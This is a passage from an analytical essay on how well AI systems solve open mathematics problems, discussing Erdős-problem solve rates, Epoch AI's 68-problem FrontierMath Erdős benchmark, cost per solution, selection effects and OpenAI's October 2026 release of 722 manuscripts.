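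That figure depends on the system used as well as on the list. Tsoukalas and colleagues also ran AlphaProof Nexus on 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a catalogue of number sequences, and proved 44 of them, or 9%. In August, *OEIS Open* (2026) gave the same 492 conjectures to general-purpose models, with one attempt and at most 50 dollars each. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30%, GPT-5.5 resolved 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash resolved 22%. The average cost per solution was between 6 and 10 dollars, compared with roughly 10 dollars for AlphaProof Nexus. Claude Fable 5 resolved 44% of a subset of 100 conjectures, with a limit of 200 dollars.

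The conjectures were the same in both tests, so a different solver could solve at least a hundred of the 448 that AlphaProof Nexus had left unsolved, at about the same cost. The mathematical significance of these conjectures is uncertain, and this result is no reason to expect the solve rate on Erdős problems to triple too. But a solve rate of 2% in one month is weak evidence of how much the next model will solve.

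### Obscurity or difficulty?

Feng and colleagues concluded that the thirteen problems Aletheia settled had stayed open because they were obscure, and the evidence for this is strong. A 1981 paper answers number 1089 in an offhand remark, apparently without its authors realising they had solved an Erdős problem. The solution to number 652 follows immediately from published results. The team's experts judged that none of the four new solutions would make a research paper by itself, and some are at the level of student exercises. The best, number 1051, is of mild interest to other mathematicians.

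The same pattern would appear even if AI were as good as the specialists, so it doesn't show that AI can solve only obscure problems.

Suppose a list starts with 200 famous problems and 800 obscure ones, and a specialist who spends a month on a problem has the skill to solve a quarter of each kind. Over the decades, specialists try all the famous problems and solve 50 of them, but try none of the obscure ones. The open list now contains 150 famous problems, none of which a specialist can solve in a month, and 800 obscure ones, of which a specialist could solve 200. If an AI with exactly the specialists' abilities then tries every open problem, it solves 200, all of them obscure.

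A weaker AI would also have solved only obscure problems, but fewer of them. So the obscurity of the early successes is consistent with any level of skill from mediocre to expert. The low solve rates and the 137 flawed answers are better evidence that Aletheia was well short of expert. Only a solution to a problem that specialists had tried and failed to solve would show that AI had surpassed them.

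### Why the most autonomous solutions were the easiest

Tao observed that AI worked most independently on the simplest problems, and this surely partly reflects a real limit of AI. A long argument has more places to go wrong, and a model working alone has nobody to point out its mistakes.

But a result counts as autonomous only if no human had to step in, and people step in when a problem is hard. A model might supply every step of an easy proof and nine of the ten steps of a hard one. The easy proof would count as autonomous, while the hard one would count as a collaboration if a mathematician supplied the missing step and would go unrecorded if nobody did. The autonomous category would then consist mostly of easy problems, even if the model did most of the work on hard ones.

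People also choose which problems to work on, and a mathematician who plans to spend weeks working with an AI system will pick a question worth the time.

Collaboration was common enough for this to matter. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counted the entries in Tao's wiki, which then had data up to the end of June, and found more for human–AI collaboration than for AI working alone. Literature search and translating proofs into Lean also had more entries than AI working alone.

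Because of this selection, the observation is a poor guide to where AI's limit lies. The autonomous category doesn't count hard problems that the AI nearly solved, so it can look static while the model is improving, then change abruptly when the model becomes able to complete the last step.

### What the announcements leave out

In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, quoted in *FrontierMath Erdős*, Tao said of AI results in mathematics, "Successes are announced and failures are not." Someone who tries 300 problems and solves three can announce the same three solutions as someone who tries only those three. Tao added that announcements often omit the cost, and that it is unclear how much guidance the AI had from mathematicians. Feng and colleagues gave their 137 flawed answers such prominence because Tao advised it.

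When failures go unreported, solvers look better than they are. The remaining problems also become harder to interpret, because nobody can tell which ones a strong model has failed to solve and which ones no model has attempted.

Forgotten solutions also inflate the count of AI's new results. Besides problems 333 and 397, Feng and colleagues name two others, 281 and 1026, for which people announced AI-assisted solutions as new and then found earlier ones. In their experience, this almost never happens with human results. They think the AI solutions were so simple that a human who found one wouldn't have thought it worth publishing separately. They consider it plausible that humans had already found *all* the AI solutions that then seemed new, perhaps as special cases of more general theorems. Any count of new AI solutions from that period is therefore an upper limit.

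The effect of ambiguous statements is less one-sided, because they can either add to a solver's successes or reduce them. If nobody checks what Erdős meant, a trivial answer passes for a solution, even when the proof is checked in Lean. Even a carefully copied statement can be wrong. Aletheia correctly solved number 75 as the website stated it, and that statement matched Erdős's paper in substance, but experts then discovered that Erdős had formulated the question wrongly. A bad statement can also make a solver fail, as when Aletheia used its attempt on a reading that nobody intended. In October 2026, Willems still counted 11 problems with ambiguous statements.

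### Would AI stop at the easy problems?

Early in 2026, it was reasonable to think that AI would solve only the easy Erdős problems. The Atlantic's *The Edge of Mathematics* acknowledged that some AI solutions to problems on the list were correct, but warned that the promised solutions to the hardest problems in mathematics "may well turn out to be empty hype".

The first sign that AI could do better came with problem 1196, which asks how large certain sets can be if no number in them divides another. People who had tried it generally began by restating it in terms of probability. GPT kept the original formulation and still found an implicit link to probability, which Tao pointed out. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto told Nature that the result was "reasonably interesting", unlike the earlier AI solutions. Barreto and Price published it in May with Tao, Jared Duker Lichtman and others.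 At least some of the problem's difficulty seems to have come from the human solvers' habit of restating it first.

Then, on 20 May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the 1946 unit distance conjecture, number 90 on the list. By September AI had also solved numbers 146 and 183. Bloom had long objected to using his list as a benchmark, partly because so many of the AI solutions were to forgotten problems. But these three problems were all famous in their fields, and mathematicians had published many papers and partial results on them. In *FrontierMath Erdős* he calls their solution "a watershed moment".

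Obscurity can't explain these cases, since specialists had tried the problems repeatedly and failed. The January reading was right about January's models, but it failed as a forecast because it assumed that the models would stay the same, and by May they had changed. Bloom noticed that until then most of the new results had come from hobbyists and undergraduates using publicly available models, whereas the unit distance result came from a model that the public could not use.

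The Atlantic's warning has held up no better outside the Erdős list. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that on 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics, with the help of internal Claude models.

None of this is visible in the monthly counts, because they give every solved problem the same weight. In Willems's data, 96 problems changed to solved in the six months from October 2025 to March 2026, and 75 in the next six. So the count fell by about a fifth during a year in which AI advanced from an olympiad exercise to the unit distance conjecture.

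The fall is hard to interpret. The earlier half-year included most of the easy gains from literature search. The figures also cover human solutions, and some humans have lost interest. Noga Alon of Princeton, who had solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that there was no point any more once AI had started to solve them. The database also lags behind events. On 17 October it still listed five problems as unresolved even though it already had a solution in Lean for each.

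Famous problems are still a small part of what AI has solved. Epoch AI cites Bloom's estimate that by August AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems whose solutions would merit a paper in a leading journal. These successes show that AI can solve such problems, but not how often, because the number of attempts is unknown. Estimating the success rate requires choosing the hard problems before the AI tries them and then reporting every failure, which Bloom and Epoch AI set out to do with their list of 68.

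## Sixty-eight hard Erdős problems chosen in advance

In August 2026 Bloom's website listed 652 open problems. Bloom chose the ones that looked most interesting and difficult, with no particular number in mind. A problem qualified only if a human's solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal and interest many people in the field. AI had already solved many of the site's easier problems and three famous ones, and specialists had given most of Bloom's choices a great deal of attention over the past few decades. The list is therefore the closest thing to a controlled test of what happens once the easy problems are solved.

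Bloom chose 65 problems, which became 68 statements in Lean. One problem asks how many colours it takes to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, so the benchmark has a separate statement for each. Another problem has two parts, each with its own statement. The benchmark counts all 68 statements as problems.

To solve one, an AI system has to prove or disprove the statement in Lean. Two older benchmarks of open problems accept only objects that a computer can check, such as a graph or a polynomial. Most open problems don't have that form, and some that seem to may have no such object to find. The designers of one of these benchmarks put that share at 10 to 40%. In *FrontierMath Erdős* a false conjecture is still a solvable problem, because the model can disprove it. (A statement that can be neither proved nor disproved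 from Lean's axioms would be unsolvable, and nobody can exclude that in advance.)

Each model gets one attempt per problem, limited to 300 dollars and 72 hours of working time. The model has a computer algebra system and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, but no internet access and no human help. A separate program checks that the model has proved exactly the original statement and hasn't added any assumptions.

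### Two out of 68

Epoch AI tested five models. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, a score of 3%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 solved none.

One of the two was number 126, which concerns how many primes divide at least one of the sums when $n$ different positive whole numbers are added in pairs. In their first joint paper, Erdős and Paul Turán proved that the number of such primes grows at least in proportion to $\log n$, and Erdős later asked several times for any improvement. Astra's best proof improves $\log n$ to $\sqrt{n}$. For a million numbers, $\log n$ is about 14 and $\sqrt{n}$ is 1,000, although both results leave out a constant factor.

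The other, number 74, is about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. The points must be coloured so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Suppose that, after deleting very few lines, any piece of a graph can be coloured with two colours. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that the whole graph could still need infinitely many. Astra showed that three colours are always enough if the number of deletions allowed grows slowly enough with the size of the piece.

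A score of two against zero is weak evidence that Astra is better than the other four models. If all five were equally good, there would be a one in five chance that the same model found both solutions. But Epoch AI later gave Astra more attempts, and it solved number 74 six times out of six and number 126 four times out of four, each time for less than $300. The other four models had each tried both problems once and failed, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference.

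The low score also depends heavily on the choice of problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems with known answers.

### What eleven times the money bought

Astra solved three more problems in Epoch AI's extra attempts, which had larger budgets and varied the model's setup, bringing its total to five. All attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Total spending therefore rose about elevenfold, or three and a half doublings, for a little under one new solution per doubling. The first two solutions cost about $10,000 each, counting failures, and the next three about $67,000 each.

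The benchmark run actually cost about 37,000 dollars, not 20,000. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices at the time, so Epoch AI used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. Attempts that reached the 300-dollar limit had therefore used 545 to 572 dollars. Astra also solved a third problem in that run, number 1, for 405 dollars, but Epoch AI left it out of the score because it was over budget. Counting that problem, Astra found three solutions in the run and two more with the remaining 183,000 dollars or so. That is still a little under one solution per doubling of spending, and the cost per solution still rises about sevenfold.

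With so few solutions, one more or one fewer lucky attempt would change these figures a lot. The figures also don't separate the two ways Epoch AI spent money, on more attempts and on longer ones. The costs of the individual solutions are more informative about the effect of allowing longer attempts.

| Problem | Result | Solved in | Cost of each solution, in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 attempts | 47, 84, 150, 183, 218, 271 |
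| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 attempts | 154, 194, 247, 249 |
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 attempts | 405, 1,384 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 attempts | 363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 attempts | 617 |

Suppose the budget had been 200 dollars. Four of the six attempts on number 74 would have succeeded and two of the four on number 126, so a single attempt at each problem would solve 0.67 + 0.5, or about 1.2 problems on average. The same calculation for other budgets gives:

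| Budget per attempt, in dollars | Expected solutions from one attempt at each problem |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 |
| 200 | 1.2 |
| 400 | 2.3 |
| 800 | 2.9 |
| 1,600 | 3.2 |

Going from 200 to 400 dollars adds more than one solution, but going from 800 to 1,600 adds only a quarter of one. The figures in the last two rows are probably too low, because the attempts in the benchmark run ended before reaching 600 dollars. Astra could also see how much of its budget remained and paced itself, so it might have worked differently with a smaller budget.

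Starting a new attempt can be better than spending more on the current one. In the benchmark run, Astra spent at least $545 on problem 548 without solving it, but it solved the problem in another attempt for $363. *FrontierMath Erdős* leaves open how best to divide a budget between longer attempts and more attempts.

### Hard problems that were easy for Astra

Astra succeeded in 14 of about 200 attempts, or 7%. If every attempt had the same 7% chance, the probability of solving problem 74 six times in a row would be about one in eight million. So the problems differ greatly in difficulty for Astra, even though Bloom chose all of them because they were hard.

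Part of the reason may be that some problems can be settled by more than one argument. On a first look, Astra's six disproofs of number 74 use three distinct arguments, and its four proofs of number 126 also use three. Its two disproofs of number 1 are essentially the same. A solver that searches partly at random should succeed more often when several arguments work, though three problems are too few to establish this.

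A problem's age did not predict how well Astra would do on it. Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and was probably the oldest Erdős problem still open. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different sum. Two examples are {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7}, and the second has a smaller largest member. Erdős conjectured that the largest member of such a set of $n$ numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$. The best earlier construction had brought the fraction down to 0.22. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be made as small as one likes.

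Number 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, turned out to have a surprisingly short proof. A tree is a connected graph without loops. The conjecture is that a graph with $n$ points and more than $(k-2)n/2$ lines contains every tree with $k$ points, for any $k$ up to $n$. Astra's proof looks at all the ways of arranging the graph's points in a row. For each arrangement it counts the lines that meet the first point. Added up over all arrangements, this comes to

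$$2m\,(n-1)!$$

where $m$ is the number of lines, because each point comes first in $(n-1)!$ arrangements and each line has two ends. The difficult step is an induction showing that, if the tree is missing from the graph, the same total can't exceed $(k-2)\,n!$. Dividing both by $2(n-1)!$ gives $m \le (k-2)n/2$, so any graph with more lines must contain the tree.

Mathematicians had proved many special cases of this conjecture in the 64 years it was open. It was hard because nobody had thought of this count, and a problem that is hard for that reason can become easy as soon as someone does. Bloom had warned that some of the 68 might have surprisingly simple solutions. Number 571 seems to be different. Bloom considers its proof the most difficult of the five, and it will take people some time to understand.

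### No solutions in 172 attempts

Astra never solved the other 63 problems. It made two to five complete attempts on each of 56 of them, 172 in all.

If each attempt had the same chance $p$ of success, the chance of 172 failures in a row would be $(1-p)^{172}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/172} \approx 0.017.$$

So with 95% confidence, the average chance of success per attempt was below about 1.7%. This average weights each problem by its number of attempts, and the limit holds even if some problems are easier than others. One more attempt at each of the 56 problems would then be expected to solve at most one.

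For any single problem, the evidence is much weaker. At the same confidence level, three failures are compatible with a chance of success per attempt as high as 63%. If two of the 56 problems were like number 548, with a one-in-three chance each time, Astra would fail all three attempts at both about 9% of the time.

Pooling the attempts hides how Astra's chances vary between problems, which affects how many more it would solve. Suppose Astra has a 1.7% chance on each of the 56 problems. It would solve about 16 of them in twenty more rounds and keep solving more after that, which is a long tail of hard cases. Now suppose it has a one-in-three chance on two of them and no chance on the other 54. The average is then 1.2%, but in twenty more rounds it would almost certainly solve those two and nothing else, which is a plateau. The 172 failures aren't enough to distinguish these cases. Trying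 a few of the problems fifty times each would be more informative than trying all of them three times, but would probably have to include failures costing tens of thousands of dollars.

### How much of the difficulty is Lean?

In some of the failures, the model may have found a proof but been unable to write it in Lean. A mathematician can cite a published theorem, but a Lean proof that relies on one needs someone to prove it in Lean first if it isn't already in the standard library. AI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages. According to Epoch AI, the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because the library lacked one deep result. A model that found a similar argument during the benchmark could not realistically have written it in Lean for $300.

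The benchmark therefore favours problems with short, elementary solutions. Astra's solutions to numbers 74 and 126 are both elementary. Any of the 63 failures could include a correct idea that took too much work to formalise, but Epoch AI's scores don't distinguish such a failure from one with no progress at all.

An October test by First Proof (2026), a project that sets AI systems research problems, had thirty experts grade ordinary written proofs instead of using Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems for 36 dollars. ProofCouncil, a system built on Astra that uses much more computing power, solved nine for 1,888 dollars. These problems were easier than the Erdős problems, since each had a known solution of at most 12 pages, so the gap between 70% and 3% doesn't measure how much harder Lean makes the task. Even without Lean, the cost rose from about 5 dollars each for the first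 seven solutions to over 900 dollars each for the next two.

### Seventeen by the end of October

On 1 September, when Epoch AI published the benchmark, five of the 68 problems had solutions. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17, a quarter of the total, according to the list that accompanies *FrontierMath Erdős*. Many of the new solutions came from a large set of proofs that OpenAI released in October. The list still showed 17 in late November, but Epoch AI updates it by hand, so the true number may have been higher.

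This is a count of solved problems and not a benchmark score. Astra's official score is still two out of 68.

In early September it was reasonable to think that most of the list formed a stable hard core. The strongest model tested had failed at least twice on each of 56 problems, and each doubling of spending was adding less than one solution. Even at one solution per doubling, Astra would have needed twelve more doublings, or about 900 million dollars, to get from five solutions to 17. An extrapolation that long is unreliable, but it gives an idea of how unpromising the remaining problems looked.

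Twelve of the 63 problems that Astra never solved now have solutions. Only seven of the 63 lie outside the group of 56, so at least five of those 56 have since been solved. Astra's repeated failures on a problem, at those budgets and with the requirement to write in Lean, therefore did not mean that the next solver would fail too.

The reason for the rise from five to 17 is less clear. It could be a better model, more attempts, or freedom from Lean during the search. Outside the benchmark, solvers weren't limited to 300 dollars and one attempt, and they could write a proof in ordinary mathematics before anyone put it into Lean. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate that the average result in OpenAI's release used between 100 and 1,000 dollars of computing. If so, the successful attempts were not vastly more expensive than Epoch AI's. But the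 estimate doesn't show how many attempts failed on these particular problems.

The count may also exaggerate how many separate obstacles have been overcome. Bloom tried to choose problems that don't immediately imply one another, but seven of them concern Sidon sets, sets of numbers in which every pair has a different sum. One new insight could conceivably solve all seven, though Bloom would find that very surprising. The three statements about colouring the plane are one question, and a proof of any of them would settle all three. The list reflects Bloom's interests as well as Erdős's, so another mathematician would have chosen a different 68, perhaps with a different share solved by now.

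On the October list, 51 problems were still open. Some may be only slightly beyond current models, and others may stay open for decades. The first 17 solutions don't show how many there are of each, for the same reason that Astra's first five didn't.

The solved problems will also complicate later scores. As of 29 October, no model that Epoch AI had tested had a published training cutoff later than June, so none could have learned the solutions, but future models might. Epoch AI's remedy is to remove any problem solved before a model's cutoff and compare all models on the rest. This keeps comparisons between new models fair, but it builds the sorting effect into the benchmark. If all 17 solved problems are removed, Astra's score will fall from two out of 68 to zero out of 51, although Astra hasn't changed. A new model could be much better than Astra and still score below 3%, because the problems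 Astra is known to be able to solve would be gone.

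## Hundreds of results from about 4,000 problems: OpenAI's release of October 2026

Many of the new solutions to Bloom's 68 problems appeared on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The manuscripts form 372 groups of results, according to Chen (2026) in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*. They came from an unreleased model that OpenAI had begun training on 28 August. In early September the model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether smooth fluid flow can break down, which carries a million-dollar prize. By 21 September it had resolved more than 100 other long-standing problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*.

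OpenAI tried a very broad list of problems and, unlike in most announcements of AI results, the number tried was made public. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) gives it as about 4,000. Most of the results came from one prompt to one agent, as Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The average result took little computing, roughly the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of OpenAI's chatbot, according to the company's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. A few results, including one on the zeta function, did not come from the standard procedure.

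### Between 4% and 9%

Some of the 372 results are not full solutions, so dividing 372 by 4,000, which gives 9.3%, overstates the solve rate. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) says each result either resolves a problem or makes substantial progress on it. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI classed 63% of the results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases, and 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof.

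| What counts as a success | Results | Share of 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution or a special case | about 335 | 8.4% |
| A full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| Any result with a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% |

The 5.9% figure is the right measure of how fast a stock of problems runs down, because a problem with a solved special case is still open. The percentages don't show how many results are both full solutions and completely checked in Lean, but the number could be anywhere from about 20 to 156.

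OpenAI warned in the repository that results without Lean proofs might contain errors, and some did. By 10 October it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal for mathematics at this level. Nobody had confirmed by then that the Lean statements matched the original problems. Such a check had reduced AlphaProof Nexus's nine successes on Erdős problems to four clear ones. OpenAI said it would add more Lean proofs as it obtained them.

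Errors in the unchecked proofs would have to be very common to change the overall rate much. About 216 results lacked a complete Lean proof. If a quarter of those turned out to be wrong, 318 results would remain, or 8.0% of the 4,000. Including or excluding special cases changes the rate more.

The average of three hours of computing, or 100 to 1,000 dollars on the rough conversion by Leech and colleagues, counts only the successful attempts. If a failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, OpenAI spent eleven times as much for each published result, or 1,100 to 11,000 dollars, and seventeen times as much for each full solution, or 1,700 to 17,000 dollars. Epoch AI's first two solutions from Astra had cost about 10,000 dollars each, counting failures. So a full solution cost about the same in both cases, given the conversion's large uncertainty, though the problems were very different.

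### An earlier rate of 45%

Leech and colleagues call the October results insanely impressive, but note that the success rate is well below the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. They don't say which problems the 45% covered or how much OpenAI spent on each problem. Without those facts, the two rates can't be compared, so the drop isn't evidence that the model had run out of easy problems.

One model can produce both figures. Suppose it solves 45% of the problems that suit it and 2% of all others. If someone chooses only problems that suit it, it scores 45%. On a list of 4,000 problems, 680 of which suit it, it solves 306 of those and 66 of the others, for a total of 372, or 9.3%.

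More attempts per problem can have a similar effect. If every attempt at every problem had a 9.3% chance of success, six attempts at each would solve about 44% of the list. Real problems differ in difficulty, so reaching 44% would take more than six attempts at each, but a success rate over six attempts still measures something different from a rate for one.

The results OpenAI published on 1 August show how much the choice of problems can matter. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents solutions or substantial progress on ten long-standing problems, found by an early version of GPT-6 Astra. One concerns how densely spheres can fill a space of many dimensions. Another settles Ehrhart's conjecture about the largest convex shape whose centre of mass is the only point with whole-number coordinates inside it. Two of the ten resolve Erdős problems. Willison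 (2026), in a piece of the same title, quotes a description of the ten as problems whose main result had not advanced for at least a decade. OpenAI's wording gives 2,000 dollars as the total cost of finding all ten solutions, or about 200 dollars each, although Willison took the 2,000 dollars to apply to each problem.

The ten problems were a selection, and OpenAI didn't publish the number of failures. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, quoted in thezvi's newsletter *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, said that the company had tried other major problems without success ("Sadly no Millennium Prize problems (yet)") but had not spent a lot on each. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on an unconfirmed rumour that the team had tried about 500 problems, which would make the solve rate 2%.

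Alpöge then gave the same ten problems to Anthropic's Claude Fable, with a generic prompt and no internet access. Fable solved five within a day. According to thezvi, Fable and OpenAI's older model Sol also solved a sixth, the existence of non-sofic groups, in an ordinary chat window.

Fable's solve rate was 50% on OpenAI's ten problems and zero on Bloom's 68. The budgets may have differed, but the main reason for the gap is surely how the problems were chosen. Bloom picked problems that looked hard, while an AI system had already solved every problem on OpenAI's list. A list chosen that way will overstate the ability of any model with strengths similar to that system's.

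Fable's result also shows that an existing model could already have solved at least half of these problems. They had stayed open partly because nobody had given them to it. Erdős problems had also stayed open through neglect, but they were mostly obscure, whereas these problems were well known in their fields.

### Did the model do worse on important problems?

The best available evidence on whether the October model solved the minor problems on its list and failed on the major ones comes from ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), which uses language models to rank problems by importance. The models compare two problems at a time on how much a solution would matter, how central the problem is to its field, how far its influence reaches and how famous it is. A statistical model then combines the comparisons into a ranking of 1,273 problems, of which the site lists the top 500.

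Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's release includes apparent proofs for 90 of the 500, or 18%, which is about twice the rate for the whole release. If OpenAI tried only some of the 500, its success rate on those was even higher. If it tried them all, it got 282 results from the other 3,500 problems, or 8%.

There are several reasons not to take this doubling at face value:

- Partial progress on a famous problem is worth a manuscript, while a special case of a minor one may not be. ProofAtlas marks 243 of its 500 problems as having some subcases solved, so there was plenty of room for partial results.
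- Some entries are parts or generalisations of other entries, so one proof can count more than once.
- Number theory supplies 117 of the 500 problems, geometry and topology 73, and theoretical computer science 57. A model that happened to be strong in those fields would do well on the list whatever the importance of the problems.
- OpenAI may have spent more on the famous problems.

Leech and colleagues are also the only source for the figure of 90. The ProofAtlas edition of 6 October marks only six entries as having a claimed solution under review, though the site had dated status notes for only 148 of the 500.

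We can roughly correct for the first of these reasons. If 63% of the 90 were full solutions, as in the release as a whole, the model fully solved about 57 of the 500, or 11%, which is still well above 5.9%. There is no sign that its success fell with importance, though it would be rash to conclude that important problems are easier for AI.

A problem is important if a lot would follow from a solution, however hard the solution is to find. Importance and difficulty tend to go together among open problems because mathematicians try the important ones more often and solve those that are easy enough. If an important problem is still open, good attempts to solve it have usually failed, but those attempts were made by people using the techniques they knew.

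One of the ten August results builds on a 2016 theorem by the computer scientist Henry Yuen about a certain kind of quantum game. Yuen proved that the chance of winning many copies of the game at once shrinks at least polynomially as the number of copies grows, and left open whether it shrinks exponentially. Yuen always meant to return to the question, and a month before the announcement gave it to GPT-5.5, which made little progress. Astra's proof starts from Yuen's paper and goes further with techniques that Yuen thinks specialists in operator theory and functional analysis probably already knew between them. The problem was hard for someone who knew only one of these fields well, but a model that has read the literature of all of them doesn't have that difficulty.

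Fame is also an imperfect guide to how many people have worked on a problem. thezvi quotes a pseudonymous insider who found AI's results awe-inspiring in other people's fields, but said that in their own field AI had usually solved a problem that only one person had seriously tried in the last decade.

An AI with exactly the specialists' abilities should have done much better on neglected problems than on famous ones, as in the earlier example. The October results don't fit that pattern. Either the model could do things that specialists could not, or specialists had given many important problems less attention than the problems' fame suggests, and probably both are true.

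### Proofs and counterexamples

A single counterexample can refute a conjecture about all objects of some kind, but a proof has to cover every case. Counterexamples suit a solver that can search quickly and check what it finds, so an AI system that relied mostly on search should produce many of them. According to Leech and colleagues, only 78 of the 372 results (21%) were counterexamples, and most of the others were general proofs.

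This is a share of the successes, so it doesn't show which kind of problem was easier for the model. That depends on how many of the 4,000 conjectures are false, which nobody knows. If 400 are false, the model refuted 78 of the 400, or 20%, and got results on 294 of the other 3,600, or 8%. If 1,200 are false, it refuted only 6.5% of them, compared with getting results on 10.5% of the rest.

But the share shows that the successes went well beyond finding examples. A benchmark that, like two older ones, accepted only objects a computer can check would have missed at least four-fifths of the October results.

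### The other 3,600 problems

OpenAI published no result from the model on about 3,630 of the problems, and no full solution to about 3,770. One low-budget attempt by this model was therefore usually not enough. OpenAI could use these results as a baseline by giving a later model the same problems and budget and seeing how many more it solves.

They are nearly useless for judging any single problem, since one failure is even weaker evidence than Astra's repeated failures on Bloom's list. They also don't show how many more problems the same model would solve if OpenAI ran the sweep again. The first sweep would be expected to give 372 results if every problem had the same 9.3% chance of producing one, but also if 372 problems were certain to produce one and the rest had no chance. A second sweep would add about 337 results in the first case and none in the second.

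The cheapest way to find out would be to retry the problems on which the model *succeeded*. Let $p$ be its chance of success on a given problem, and suppose the two attempts are independent. Then

$$P(\text{first attempt only}) = p(1-p) = P(\text{second attempt only}).$$

Summed over the whole list, the expected number of new results in a second sweep equals the expected number of old results the model would fail to find again. If it found 60% of its 372 results again, a second sweep through the other problems should add about 149. Retrying the 372 would take about a tenth as many attempts as retrying the rest, but the model must not have seen the solutions in the meantime. On Bloom's list, Astra solved two problems on every counted attempt and three others only some of the time, which suggests that the truth lies between the two extremes.

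Even a second sweep would provide little evidence about what larger budgets could achieve. OpenAI used a swarm of about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account that the agents reached the solution about 88 hours after the first ones started. Nobody knows whether a single agent would have found it in three hours, or how many of the 3,600 problems a swarm would solve.

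Failure at a high budget isn't conclusive either. OpenAI's agents tried all the open Millennium Prize problems and did not solve the Riemann hypothesis, but Alpöge proved it with Claude models eleven weeks later.

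## When one solution makes other problems easier

The low-hanging-fruit argument assumes that solving one problem leaves the others as hard as before. In 2026 several famous results followed one another within weeks. The earlier solutions could have made the later ones much easier, or a new model could have been able to solve all of the problems in any order. Telling these explanations apart requires checking what each later proof used from the earlier one.

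### From distances to sums and products

Erdős wanted to know how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among $n$ points in the plane. A row of points gives $n-1$ such pairs, and a square grid gives about $2n$. Erdős got slightly more than any fixed multiple of $n$ by choosing the scale of the grid carefully. He conjectured in 1946 that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that for every positive $\varepsilon$ the count stays below $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ once $n$ is large enough. In May 2026 OpenAI's model disproved this by finding arrangements with more than $n^{1+c}$ pairs for some fixed positive $c$.

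Erdős's grid consists of the numbers $a+bi$, where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers. The counterexample uses richer number systems called number fields. For example, the numbers $a+b\sqrt2$, where $a$ and $b$ are fractions, form a number field of degree 2, because it takes two fractions to specify each number. The model used fields of ever higher degree. In a comment that OpenAI published with the result, Alon called the tools "fairly sophisticated". People had thought of using number fields before, according to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), but perhaps most experts believed the conjecture, so they had little reason to persist.

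The next result came before the end of May. Take a set $A$ of $n$ numbers and form all sums and all products of two members. If $A$ is {1, 2, …, n}, there are only $2n-1$ sums but far more products. If $A$ is the first $n$ powers of 2, there are only $2n-1$ products but $n(n+1)/2$ sums. The sum-product conjecture is that no large set has both counts well below $n^2$. In *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026) constructed sets for which both counts are below $n^{2-c}$, where $c$ is a positive constant. They sketch how to get an explicit value of 0.00000087 for $c$, but any positive value refutes the conjecture.

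The construction multiplies every member of a set $G$, which has few products, by every member of a set $P$, which has few sums. Mathematicians had already tried this with powers of 2 as $G$, but powers of 2 spread out so fast that the number of products falls by only a logarithmic factor. A number field of degree $d$ allows a much denser $G$, and the number of products drops to at most $n^2/2^d$, where $n$ is the size of the resulting set. Since $n$ is roughly $K^d$ for some constant $K$, the factor $2^d$ is a fixed power of $n$. If $K$ were 1,000, for example, it would be about $n^{0.1}$.

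OpenAI's counterexample inspired Bloom and colleagues to reconsider number fields of large degree, though they used no theorem from its proof. Their own construction needed far less number theory than OpenAI's, and Jacques Martinet had already constructed suitable fields in the 1970s. They discussed ideas with GPT-5.5 Pro, which suggested a short proof of one lemma, but the main ideas were human. Much of the problem's difficulty had been in knowing where to look, and an AI result in a neighbouring area removed that difficulty for everyone.

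This help didn't extend to sets of whole numbers, the case Erdős mainly cared about, because the degree of the fields in the new construction has to grow with the size of the set. In October, Lemley and Chew (2026) proved in *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions* that the same method can't give counterexamples within any fixed number field. Refuting the conjecture for whole numbers would therefore take a different idea.

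### The zero-free strip

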